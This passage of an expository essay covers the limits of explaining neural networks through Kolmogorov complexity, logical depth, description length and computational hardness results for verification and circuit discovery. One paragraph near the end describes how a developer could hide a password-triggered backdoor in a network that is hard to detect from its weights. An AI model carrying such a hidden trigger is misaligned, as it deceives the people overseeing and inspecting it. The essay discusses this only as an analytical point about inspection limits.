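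The slack also shows how strong that evidence is. If an object has a depth of a billion steps with a slack of 100 bits, every faster program for it is more than 100 bits longer than the shortest. Anyone who thinks the object arose quickly has to accept a coincidence comparable to calling 100 coin tosses in a row correctly. Bennett also proved a slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability (*what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, 2012).

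Ay and colleagues found that, under some technical conditions, a string whose effective complexity exceeds a low threshold has astronomically large depth. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the length of the string's shortest program (a few dozen for a string of a billion bits), plus some constants. Anything a near-shortest program can produce in a reasonable time therefore has low effective complexity, so effective complexity is a poor way to tell one man-made object from another.

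### A limit on the complexity of trained weights

A training run is a computation, so it gives an upper limit on the K of the weights it produces. Take the shortest program that prints the training code, the shortest that prints the data, and the shortest that prints the random seed, which is the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Add a fixed instruction to run all three and then carry out the training. The result is a program that prints the weights, and therefore:

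K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random seed) + a constant

This is a case of a general rule that Finzi and colleagues state: applying a function f to x can raise K by at most K(f) plus a constant. "Code" here includes the architecture, the learning rate and every other setting. The run also has to be repeatable to the last digit. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so one must either fix the order or count a record of the differences as more data.

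A complete description of a network's weights also describes its behaviour, so K of the behaviour is at most K of the weights plus another constant. The training recipe is also a complete description of the behaviour.

The limit is most striking when there is almost no data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go entirely by playing against itself. Suppose a similar Go program has 20 million weights of 32 bits each, or 640 million bits. Suppose also that the rules of Go, the training code and all the routines it needs fit into a megabyte (8 million bits), and that the seed has 64 bits. The data term is zero because the program generates its own games.

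So K of the weights is at most about 8 million bits, an eightieth of the size of the file. The network is not complex by von Neumann's criterion, because it has a description far shorter than its list of weights. Its effective complexity is also low, because effective complexity can exceed K only by the small margin that the definition allows. But someone who has read the code, the rules and the seed knows nothing about why the network prefers one opening move to another. To find out what it would play, they have to run the training, which gives them 640 million bits that they still cannot explain. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point using AlphaZero's chess play. Both the standard theory of information and Kolmogorov's version seem to imply that the program learned next to nothing, and Finzi and colleagues say this is clearly wrong.

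A program for perfect Go is shorter still, at a page or two. It tries every possible continuation to the end of the game and works backwards to find the best move, but no computer could finish choosing the first move in the lifetime of the universe. K does not reflect this, because its definition sets no limit on running time.

Depth does account for running time, and it better matches what makes the self-play network difficult. Turning our short description into weights takes thousands of hours on specialised chips. This does not prove that the network is deep, because another program, only a little longer than the shortest, may print the same weights in a minute. The sixteen numbers of the hand-made parity network would be shallow even if a month of training had produced them, because anyone can write them down directly.

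Jukic suggests that interpreting a network fully would take at least as much computation as training it, since there is no way of "cheating logical depth". Logical depth is the time needed to produce an object from a short description. Jukic calls his applications of depth to neural networks very loose, and admits that training is probably not the shortest program for producing a network. A more basic difficulty is that an interpretability researcher already has the weights. The time spent on training sets no minimum on the time needed to analyse them, just as a mathematical proof that took centuries to find may take an afternoon to read.

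Depth would rule out an account that is both short and quick to use. If a network's behaviour is deep, every program that reproduces it quickly is, by definition, much longer than the shortest program that reproduces it at all. Most people who ask for an explanation of a network want one that is both short and quick to use, so depth could be an obstacle for them. But nobody has shown that any particular trained network is deep in this sense.

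### Scoring an explanation

K applies to exact descriptions, but most explanations of networks contain errors. Such explanations can be compared using the minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models of data. Each explanation's score is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its errors, and the lowest score is best. Finzi and colleagues write this score as L(H) − log P(x | H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis H and −log P(x | H) is the length of the data x when encoded using H.

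Suppose damp wiring makes a twenty-switch lamp give the wrong result for 100 of its 1,048,576 settings. Naming one setting takes 20 bits, and a sentence takes 5 bits per character, as before.

| Account | Bits to state it | Settings it gets wrong | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full table | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| "The lamp is always off" | 110 | about half | about 1,048,576 | about 1,048,686 |
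| "An odd number of switches is on" | 155 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,155 |
| A 100-character rule that mentions the damp | 500 | 10 | 200 | 700 |

When half the settings are wrong, marking every row as right or wrong, at one bit per row, takes fewer bits than naming the wrong ones. The rule that mentions the damp is three times as long as the parity rule, but it gives a shorter total description because it saves 1,800 bits of corrections. A further clause that fixed only one more setting would be worth adding only if it took less than 20 bits.

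This is a sensible way to balance simplicity against accuracy, and it gives partial explanations credit for what they cover. It has two weaknesses for interpretability. Every mistake adds about the same number of bits, so an explanation could treat a network's one dangerous output as a 20-bit exception and still get the best score. Running time isn't counted, so the training recipe gets an excellent score as an explanation of the Go network, with 8 million bits and no mistakes.

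Finzi and colleagues limit running time and take the program with the lowest total score among those that finish within the limit. They call the length of that program the epiplexity of the data, and the bits left over the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power could learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer.

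The researchers tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, which means there was a lot of structure to learn. Given the starting row, the Kolmogorov complexity K of the result is tiny under all three rules, so only the measures with a time limit distinguish them.

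If the time limit is shorter than AlphaZero's training run, the training recipe no longer counts as a description of the network, and the best remaining description may be much longer. Epiplexity still measures what a program can extract from data, but a person may be unable to follow that program.

### Theorems about the limits of explanation

Several recent papers use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that complete explanations of AI systems are impossible. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the system's function f. The central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for g would also be a program for f, and K(f) would be smaller than assumed.

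The theorem is correct but implies much less than it seems to. K(f) is the length of the shortest possible program and may be far smaller than the network, as it is for the Go player. The theorem therefore does not rule out a perfect account that is an eightieth as long as the weights. It also allows an account shorter than K(f) to be wrong on only one input in a million.

Rao also gives limits for smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the input. One can approximate such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and giving one value for each. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 boxes and 100 inputs need 10^100. Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This can be true only of the smooth functions that are hardest to describe, because a function that always returns 5 is smooth and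 has a very short description however many inputs it has. Rao adds that explanations can be far simpler if they need to cover only the neighbourhood of one input, where a smooth function is nearly constant. However, "For inputs very close to this one, the output is about 0.7" would then count as an explanation, and few people would accept it as one even though it is accurate.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the system performs. They prove that no AI system can combine a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness of that explanation. A completely faithful explanation, in their sense, is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output. Suppose that the system gives the right answer y to a question x with probability Q(y | x). With the explanation in hand,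 one can encode y in about −log Q(y | x) bits, which is a small number if the system performs well. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y. So, apart from some small terms:

length of explanation − log Q(y | x) ≥ K(y | x)

K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer y from the question x. If right answers are complex and the system assigns them high probabilities, the explanation has to be long.

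But K(y | x) can never be much more than the length of the answer, because a program can just print the answer. If a network only has to output "cat" or "dog", the right-hand side is about one bit, and the inequality allows an explanation of almost no length, however large the network is. If a chatbot gives a 500-word answer, the inequality can require an explanation of about 500 words, which takes two minutes to read. Suzuki and Wang point out that a network's internal values can also be counted as part of its output. This would raise the limit on K(y | x), but the explanation would then have to reproduce all those values too.

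They also concede that their inequality would cause no trouble if a short program could give the right answers. They doubt that one exists because text generation was not good enough until large language models arrived. This is fair evidence that people cannot easily find a short program that runs quickly, but much weaker evidence about K, which allows unlimited running time.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Rao and argues that the valuable part of a language model is the part nobody can explain. It still gives interpretability a role in narrowing the most dangerous blind spots and building local understanding. The title's general claim is hard to reconcile with the circuit OpenAI traced for closing quotation marks, which is useful and which researchers have explained for that task.

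### Short programs and human readers

These theorems limit what people can understand only if a description's length is a good guide to whether a person can understand it. Rao makes this connection by definition, counting a function as interpretable if its K is below a threshold that represents human cognitive capacity. But some encryption routines fit on half a page of code and would pass any reasonable threshold. A programmer can follow each line, but cannot tell without running the routine how changing one letter of the message will change the output.

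Suzuki and Wang make the weaker claim that an explanation must be short for people to understand it, though shortness is not enough. They calculate that a person reading day and night at a normal speed would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the weights of a small language model, with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each, would take fourteen years. Nobody could memorise them either, since the record for memorising digits of π is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. These figures are a good reason not to count a list of weights as an explanation. But the recipe for the Go network explains just as little, even though it would take only seventeen hours to read.

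Even the weaker claim depends on what one wants from an explanation. A telephone directory for a large city may have a K of tens of millions of bits, but nobody finds it mysterious, because people look up one name at a time. The Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. Probably no one has read them all, but thousands of programmers can maintain it because each understands a part. An explanation of a network could be far too long for one person to read and still be useful in the same way, if it had a good index and each part made sense on its own.

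If the K of a network's behaviour is large, no short account of all of it exists for any reader, human or machine. But by Chaitin's theorem, no one can prove that the K of a particular network's behaviour is above a few thousand bits or so. Researchers who search for a short account and fail may therefore never be able to prove that none exists.

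## Complexity as the cost of predicting or explaining

A short account of a system is of no use if finding it, or working out what follows from it, takes too long. The recipe for the Go network was an example. Computer scientists have a well-developed theory of how much computation it takes to answer a question, and some of its oldest results concern questions that no amount of computation can answer.

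### Questions that no program can answer for every program

Von Neumann relied on Turing's discovery that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. To see why, suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check what that program does with its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as described.

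The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing "cat" for at least one input. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution of the halting problem. Pick a program Q that does print "cat" for some input. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, write a program R that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then does whatever Q would do. If P stops, R behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If P runs forever, R never prints anything and lacks it. Checking R for the property would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no program can do in general. (If a program that runs forever has the property in question,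 the same argument works with Q chosen to lack it.)

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, apply Rice's theorem to explanation. They define reverse engineering a circuit as supplying a compact program that takes a desired change in the circuit's behaviour and finds the smallest set of alterations that would achieve it. If the circuit already behaves as desired, the program must return no alterations. A general method for producing such programs would therefore also decide whether any given circuit has any given behaviour, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

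These theorems concern methods that must work for every program. A particular system may still be easy to predict or explain. Gurushankar and Grover describe a square grid of nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal. To divert the message to the node in row i and column j, one alters the |i − j| nodes that link that node to the diagonal. A few lines of instructions cover every destination in a grid of any size.

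### Why cost is the real issue for a finite network

Gurushankar and Grover's impossibility proof needs nodes that can hold infinitely many different values. With finitely many values, they show, the circuit is equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states. Real networks store every weight and activation in a fixed number of bits, and most accept inputs only up to some maximum size. Anyone with enough time can therefore settle any question about such a network's outputs by trying every input. (A language model that can write to an unlimited external memory and read it back is a possible exception, since the model and memory together resemble a Turing machine.)

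Trying every combination of the lamp's twenty switches takes about a million runs, which a laptop can finish almost instantly. A network that classifies black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible inputs, or about 10^236, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Loops make prediction harder, because working out the response to even a single input may then take too long. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, consider circuits of on-off neurons in which signals can loop, as they do in brains. Each neuron has at most six connections, and its weights come from a small fixed set of whole numbers. The question is whether switching on the input neuron will ever make the output neuron fire. Because the circuit is finite, running it always answers the question eventually, but that may take an exponential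 number of steps.

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps is polynomial, meaning that for a problem of size n it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sharma and Srivastava prove that predicting their circuits is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Hardly any experts expect such problems to have a method that is always fast. By contrast, a network without loops produces its output in one pass through its layers.

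### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with less work than running it. His best-known example is rule 30, the cellular automaton on which Finzi and colleagues' language models made no progress. In rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. In rule 90, which is simpler, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Here are both rules, starting from a single 1 with zeros on either side.

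| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

In step 2 of rule 30, for instance, the middle cell becomes 0 because it and its left neighbour were both 1.

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, or any other power of two, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two starting cells that many places to its left and right was 1. Someone can therefore compute the state after 1,000 steps in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps, without filling in the rows between. Wolfram believes that the middle column of rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, has no such shortcut. The rows above do not prove this, since a person who had never noticed the shortcut for rule 90 might have said the same of that rule.

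"Less work" also needs a careful definition. A cell's value two steps from now depends on only five cells, so anyone with a 32-row table can run either automaton two steps at a time and halve the number of steps. Any useful definition of irreducibility has to exclude speedups of this kind.

### Wolfram's argument about trained networks

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) argues that training works by making use of irreducible processes. The evidence comes mainly from very simple systems that can be drawn in full. One was a three-colour cellular automaton whose rule is a list of 27 outcomes. Wolfram began with a rule that did nothing and repeatedly changed one outcome at random, discarding the change if it took the pattern's lifetime further from a target of exactly 40 steps. This eventually produced rules that hit the target. Different runs reached it in visibly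 different ways, and none seemed to use the sort of step-by-step mechanism an engineer would build.

In another experiment, each cell could follow either of two rules at each step, and random changes decided which. The target was a pattern that survived for 50 steps. Wolfram could build a simple solution by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place. Random changes usually produced a tangled solution instead, which worked just as well. He also trained a grid of this kind to compute a numerical function, using 50,000 random changes, and again could not identify a mechanism.

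He concludes that training picks out, from an enormous range of complicated computations, one that happens to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms. People can therefore expect to explain limited parts of a trained network, but not to find a "general narrative explanation" of the whole.

The second experiment is good evidence that training can miss an easily explained solution. The evidence that the solutions it finds are irreducible is weaker, and consists largely of pictures that look complicated. The experiment also uses random mutation, whereas most networks are trained by calculating which way to adjust each weight to reduce error. OpenAI's researchers did find a recognisable mechanism for closing quotation marks, although in a model they had trained with most of its weights forced to zero. Wolfram could call this one of his pockets of reducibility, but his argument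 would then need an estimate of how large the pockets are, which he doesn't have.

A system can also have predictable coarse features when its details are irreducible. After a million steps of rule 30, the row has 2,000,001 cells and begins 11001. One can know this without running the automaton, because the first five cells of each row depend only on the first five of the row before, and they alternate between 11001 and 11011. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that some cellular automata become predictable when fine detail is ignored, while others do not. Whether a trained network resembles the predictable group or the unpredictable one depends on what one wants to know about it.

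Even if a network without loops were irreducible, predicting its output for one input would take no more computation than running it, which takes a computer a moment. The questions that require much more computation are about many inputs at once, or about which of many parts matter, and researchers have proved theorems about these questions for neural networks specifically.

### Verifying what a network will never do

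Suppose a network controls a valve and its owner wants to be sure that no input will make it open the valve. To say how hard this is, we need a standard of comparison. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives one in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In his example, somebody at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group called a clique. Anyone with the data can quickly check a proposed list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

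The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. The class P contains those that some fast method can answer. A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The clique problem is NP-complete, and so is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for its variables makes a given logical formula true.

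*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build logical operations from the ordinary neurons described earlier, which replace a negative total with zero and are called ReLU neurons. With inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron that computes 1 − x works as "not". A neuron that adds three inputs and subtracts 2 gives 1 only when all three are 1, so it works as "and". "Or" can be built from those two. Any logical formula can therefore be turned into a network of similar size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

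Anyone who could tell whether such a network ever outputs 1 could therefore tell whether the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether any input opens the valve is NP-complete. Deciding whether no input does is coNP-complete, and coNP is the class of problems where a "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety. If P and NP differ, as nearly everyone in the field believes, no verification method can be both fast and correct for all ReLU networks, though a particular network may still be easy to verify.

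### Which models have cheap explanations

Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to explain single decisions made by decision diagrams, perceptrons and ReLU networks. A decision diagram is a slight generalisation of a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

A porch light that comes on when at least one of three motion sensors detects something illustrates their questions. Suppose A and B have detected movement and C has not. The minimum change that would turn the light off involves two sensors. A sufficient reason for the light being on is that A detected movement, since the light is then on whatever B and C do. For the parity lamp, a sufficient reason always has to include every switch. One can also count completions. If we know only that A detected nothing, three of the four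 possible states of B and C turn the light on.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs change it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs or fewer form a sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Are these particular inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

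Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions about whether some choice works in every case. The hardest of these are probably harder than NP-complete problems, because there may be no quick way to check even a correct choice. #P is the class of counting versions of NP problems, such as counting the cliques of size 300 in a graph.

The network is never easier to explain than the other two models, and it is harder than both for three of the four questions, which agrees with the common opinion that networks are less interpretable. The results give less support to the common opinion that decision trees are transparent, since finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further assumption, that the minimum-change question is easier for a restricted type of network with 6 layers than for the same type with 36, although the question is already NP-complete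 for networks with a few layers. Later papers extend the approach to other models, including sums of simpler functions in *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and combinations of several models in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025).

All these classes describe how the work grows as models get larger, so we cannot use them to rank two particular models. A perceptron with a million inputs is in the easy column, but most people would rather explain the three-neuron hallway network. Barceló and colleagues treat computational complexity as something one can compare with people's intuitions about interpretability, and do not claim that it is the right definition.

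### Finding circuits inside a network

Interpretability researchers often want to know which parts of a network produce a behaviour, as OpenAI's researchers did for quotation marks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) turns many versions of this question into precisely defined problems for ReLU networks. A circuit here is a set of neurons and the connections between them. It is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. Some versions of the problem require this for one input and others for every possible input.

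| Question | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can k neurons or fewer carry the output over when their activations are copied from another run? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
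| Is there a sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable to it? | P | open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The copying in the third row is called activation patching, and researchers use it very often.

One proof in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) turns the Facebook problem into a four-layer network with one neuron for each user, one for each friendship, and two more. With the weights used in the proof, a sufficient circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exists exactly when k of the users are all friends with one another. For a clique of 300, the circuit has 45,152 neurons. A program that could quickly find small circuits in every network could therefore also find the clique quickly.

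Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods that come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, methods that can get within any percentage of it one chooses, and several kinds of randomized method. Looking only for small circuits probably doesn't help either. For some NP-complete problems, the running time grows exponentially only with a number k that stays small in practice, for example as 2^k × n. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about a million steps. Finding small sufficient circuits is probably not one of these problems, and the obvious alternative, trying every set of 10 neurons out of 1,000, means checking about 2.6 × 10^23 sets.

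The problem in the last row of the table can be solved quickly because it requires much less. The method starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time, running the network after each removal, until the output changes. It then puts back the last neuron removed. The resulting circuit works, and that neuron is indispensable to it. A network with 1,000 neurons needs at most 1,000 runs. But the circuit may contain many other neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a widely used program for automated circuit discovery works in much the same way, dropping one component at a time if the output barely changes. They think this explains why such programs often give interesting results and why their circuits tend to contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs.

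Newer methods have the same limit. The computation required by *CircuitLasso*, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it examines. No polynomial-time method can always return the smallest sufficient circuit unless P = NP. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims instead at automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. This is compatible with the hardness results, since a program can guarantee that its circuits are correct without guaranteeing that it will always finish quickly.

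### Ramaswamy's barrier for neural circuits

Similar questions arise for living brains, where each answer requires an experiment. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) considers an experimenter who silences chosen neurons in an animal and checks whether it still performs some behaviour. Ramaswamy formulates six questions and proves that all of them are NP-hard. One asks for the smallest set of neurons that can produce the behaviour alone, and another asks which neurons are vital, meaning that silencing any one of them abolishes the behaviour. Sharma and Srivastava later showed that four of the six are PSPACE-hard when circuits contain loops, because answering them is at least as hard as predicting the circuit.

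Ramaswamy compares this with what is feasible. Most of the species he considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their average lifetime, so even one experiment per neuron, at one a second, would take longer than the animal lives.

He concludes that answering the six questions in general takes exponentially many experiments unless P = NP. His proof doesn't establish this, for two reasons. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time methods, but running time can grow faster than any polynomial and still be far below exponential. NP-hardness also applies to the total work, including calculations between experiments, rather than to the number of experiments alone. Someone who knew the complete wiring and how every neuron responds could simulate the animal's brain without doing any experiments, though the computing time might be impractically long. The comparison of neurons with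 seconds doesn't depend on any of this and seems to be the stronger part of his argument.

### From theorem to practice

A problem is NP-complete because of its worst cases, which may be rare. The networks in the proofs are artificial, with a social network or a logical formula written into their weights, and no one expects ordinary training on photographs to produce them. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while practical programs work well on the problems people care about. Programs for satisfiability are an example. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using these programs for circuits too, because any question in NP can be translated efficiently into a satisfiability problem. This approach covers the one-input questions they proved NP-complete, but probably not finding a small circuit that is correct for every input.

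Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which different methods disagree about the same circuit, or find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. These results are weak evidence about trained networks in general, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem, and nobody has proved that the networks people train are hard cases.

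Worst cases matter more if somebody is trying to hide something. Since ReLU neurons can compute any logical formula, a dishonest developer could build a password-checking routine into a network, so that it misbehaves only when the input contains the password. If the routine is as secure as those that protect passwords on computers, finding the password from the weights should be about as hard as breaking the routine. An inspector might notice the odd neurons and still be unable to tell what input activates them.

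The difference between exact and approximate answers is often just as important. Counting a network's completions exactly is #P-complete, but anyone can estimate the proportion that give "yes" by fixing the known inputs and choosing the others at random. Ten thousand runs usually give the proportion to within one percentage point, however large the network. Barceló and colleagues show that there is probably no fast way to get the count itself to within a small percentage of its true value for networks, though there is for perceptrons. Both results can hold because a limit on percentage error is much stricter for rare events. If a faulty lamp with twenty switches goes wrong in just one of its 1,048,576 settings, ten thousand random trials have less than a one per cent chance of finding it. An estimate that the lamp never goes wrong is within one in a million of the true proportion, but it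 misses the fault an inspector is looking for.

Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast approximations to the size of the smallest circuit. They leave for future work circuits whose outputs may differ slightly from the full network's. Most published explanations are approximate in that way, so the theorems apply to them less directly than the list of hard problems suggests.

### Which assumptions still stood at the end of 2026

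Turing's and Rice's theorems need no unproved assumptions, and neither does the statement that a problem is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete. Concluding that such a problem has no fast method does require one, which for almost all the results above is that P ≠ NP. This was still unproved on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes it is true but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that it is true at 96 per cent (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

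Some of the comparisons need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Finding a circuit that works for every input is strictly harder than finding one for a single input only if NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ, and they could be equal even if P ≠ NP. The claim that looking for small circuits doesn't make the search manageable depends on the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP and so is also unproven.

The exponential time hypothesis says that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, even when each clause has only three terms. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that their models had found. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof. The hypothesis implied FPT ≠ W[1], so one reason to believe that conjecture is gone, though it may still be true. Any claim, including Ramaswamy's, that explaining networks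 takes exponential time, and not just more than polynomial time, now needs a different argument.

The refutation has had no effect on what anyone can compute. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm does better than trying every possible assignment only for formulas with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

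There was also progress in the other direction in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers that can be used, for example, to count the ways of matching people to jobs. Aaronson explains that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with polynomially many operations. Computing permanents is a standard #P-complete problem, so this is a step towards proving that counting a network's completions is hard. It isn't a proof, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation in October, and he raised it to 96 after this result.

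## Organisms and brains as test cases

Breeding fruit flies is copying rather than building, so it doesn't show that flies are complex under the build-versus-understand criterion. Two flies in a jar with some food will produce more in about ten days, even if their owner doesn't know how a fly works, because the flies copy themselves and copying takes little understanding. Copying a file of network weights likewise doesn't count as building a network.

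Evolution produced flies without a model to copy, but it took more than three billion years, which is hardly easy. An engineer who wanted to build a fly from raw chemicals would not know how to start. By that standard, we can neither produce a fly nor explain one, so the criterion is inconclusive for now. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon pointed out in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that copying a cell takes exactly as much information as producing the first one through evolution. Copying is enormously faster, however, so we cannot use the number of bits to judge which kind of production is easy.

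A fertilised egg is closer to a trained network. Simon distinguished blueprints, which describe a finished thing, from recipes, which describe how to make it, and he thought that DNA works mostly as a recipe. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit for human DNA at 6 billion bits. Even with von Neumann's old figure of 10 billion neurons and only a thousand connections each, naming the target of every connection in a human brain would take about 330 trillion bits, or 55,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't list the connections, which must instead depend on chance, experience and general rules of growth. A full recipe for a particular adult brain would need to include a record of the chance events and the experience.

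### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes 14 imaginary machines, each more elaborate than the last. Course notes from Sarah Lawrence College give the book's moral as his "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", meaning that it is easier to invent a machine that does something than to work out from a machine's behaviour what is inside it.

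One of the simplest vehicles is a cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor on each back wheel. Notes from the University of Sussex describe four ways to wire it. The wires can run straight back or cross over, and more light can make a motor run faster or slower. Suppose the sensors give readings from 0 to 10. An exciting wire sets the wheel's speed to the reading, and an inhibiting wire sets it to 10 minus the reading. With a lamp ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 6 and the right one 4. The cart turns towards the side with the slower wheel.

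| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Turns | Braitenberg's word for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Exciting, straight | 6 | 4 | Away from the lamp | Coward |
| 2b | Exciting, crossed | 4 | 6 | Towards the lamp | Aggressive |
| 3a | Inhibiting, straight | 4 | 6 | Towards the lamp | Loves the lamp |
| 3b | Inhibiting, crossed | 6 | 4 | Away from the lamp | Explorer |

At this moment vehicles 2b and 3a move identically, but they behave differently as they get closer to the lamp. When the readings have risen to 8 and 6, the wheels of 2b turn at 6 and 8, and it then rams the lamp. The wheels of 3a have slowed to 2 and 4, and it comes to rest facing the lamp.

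Anyone who can solder could build all four carts in an afternoon. Working out their mechanisms just by watching them is harder, and partly impossible, because different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, as the two designs for the hallway lamp do. Braitenberg made this point in a passage that Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) quotes, and added that people tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when they analyse it. The lab has students test that claim by showing three people a group of light-seeking robots, two of which carry lamps on their backs, and recording whether the observers use words like "wants".

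His argument assumes that the observer can't look inside the system, whereas anyone who studies a trained network can. Looking inside helps, but less than one might expect. According to Brown University's notes on *Vehicles*, it is still quite hard to explain how a mechanism produces the behaviour one sees, even with the wiring diagram. Students had long been building vehicles 2 and 3 when Iñaki Rañó wrote *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3*, which he describes as the first comprehensive theoretical analysis of their behaviour. Vehicle 4's motors speed up with more light only to a certain point and then slow down, and the Sussex notes say that one has to run such a vehicle to find out what it will do.

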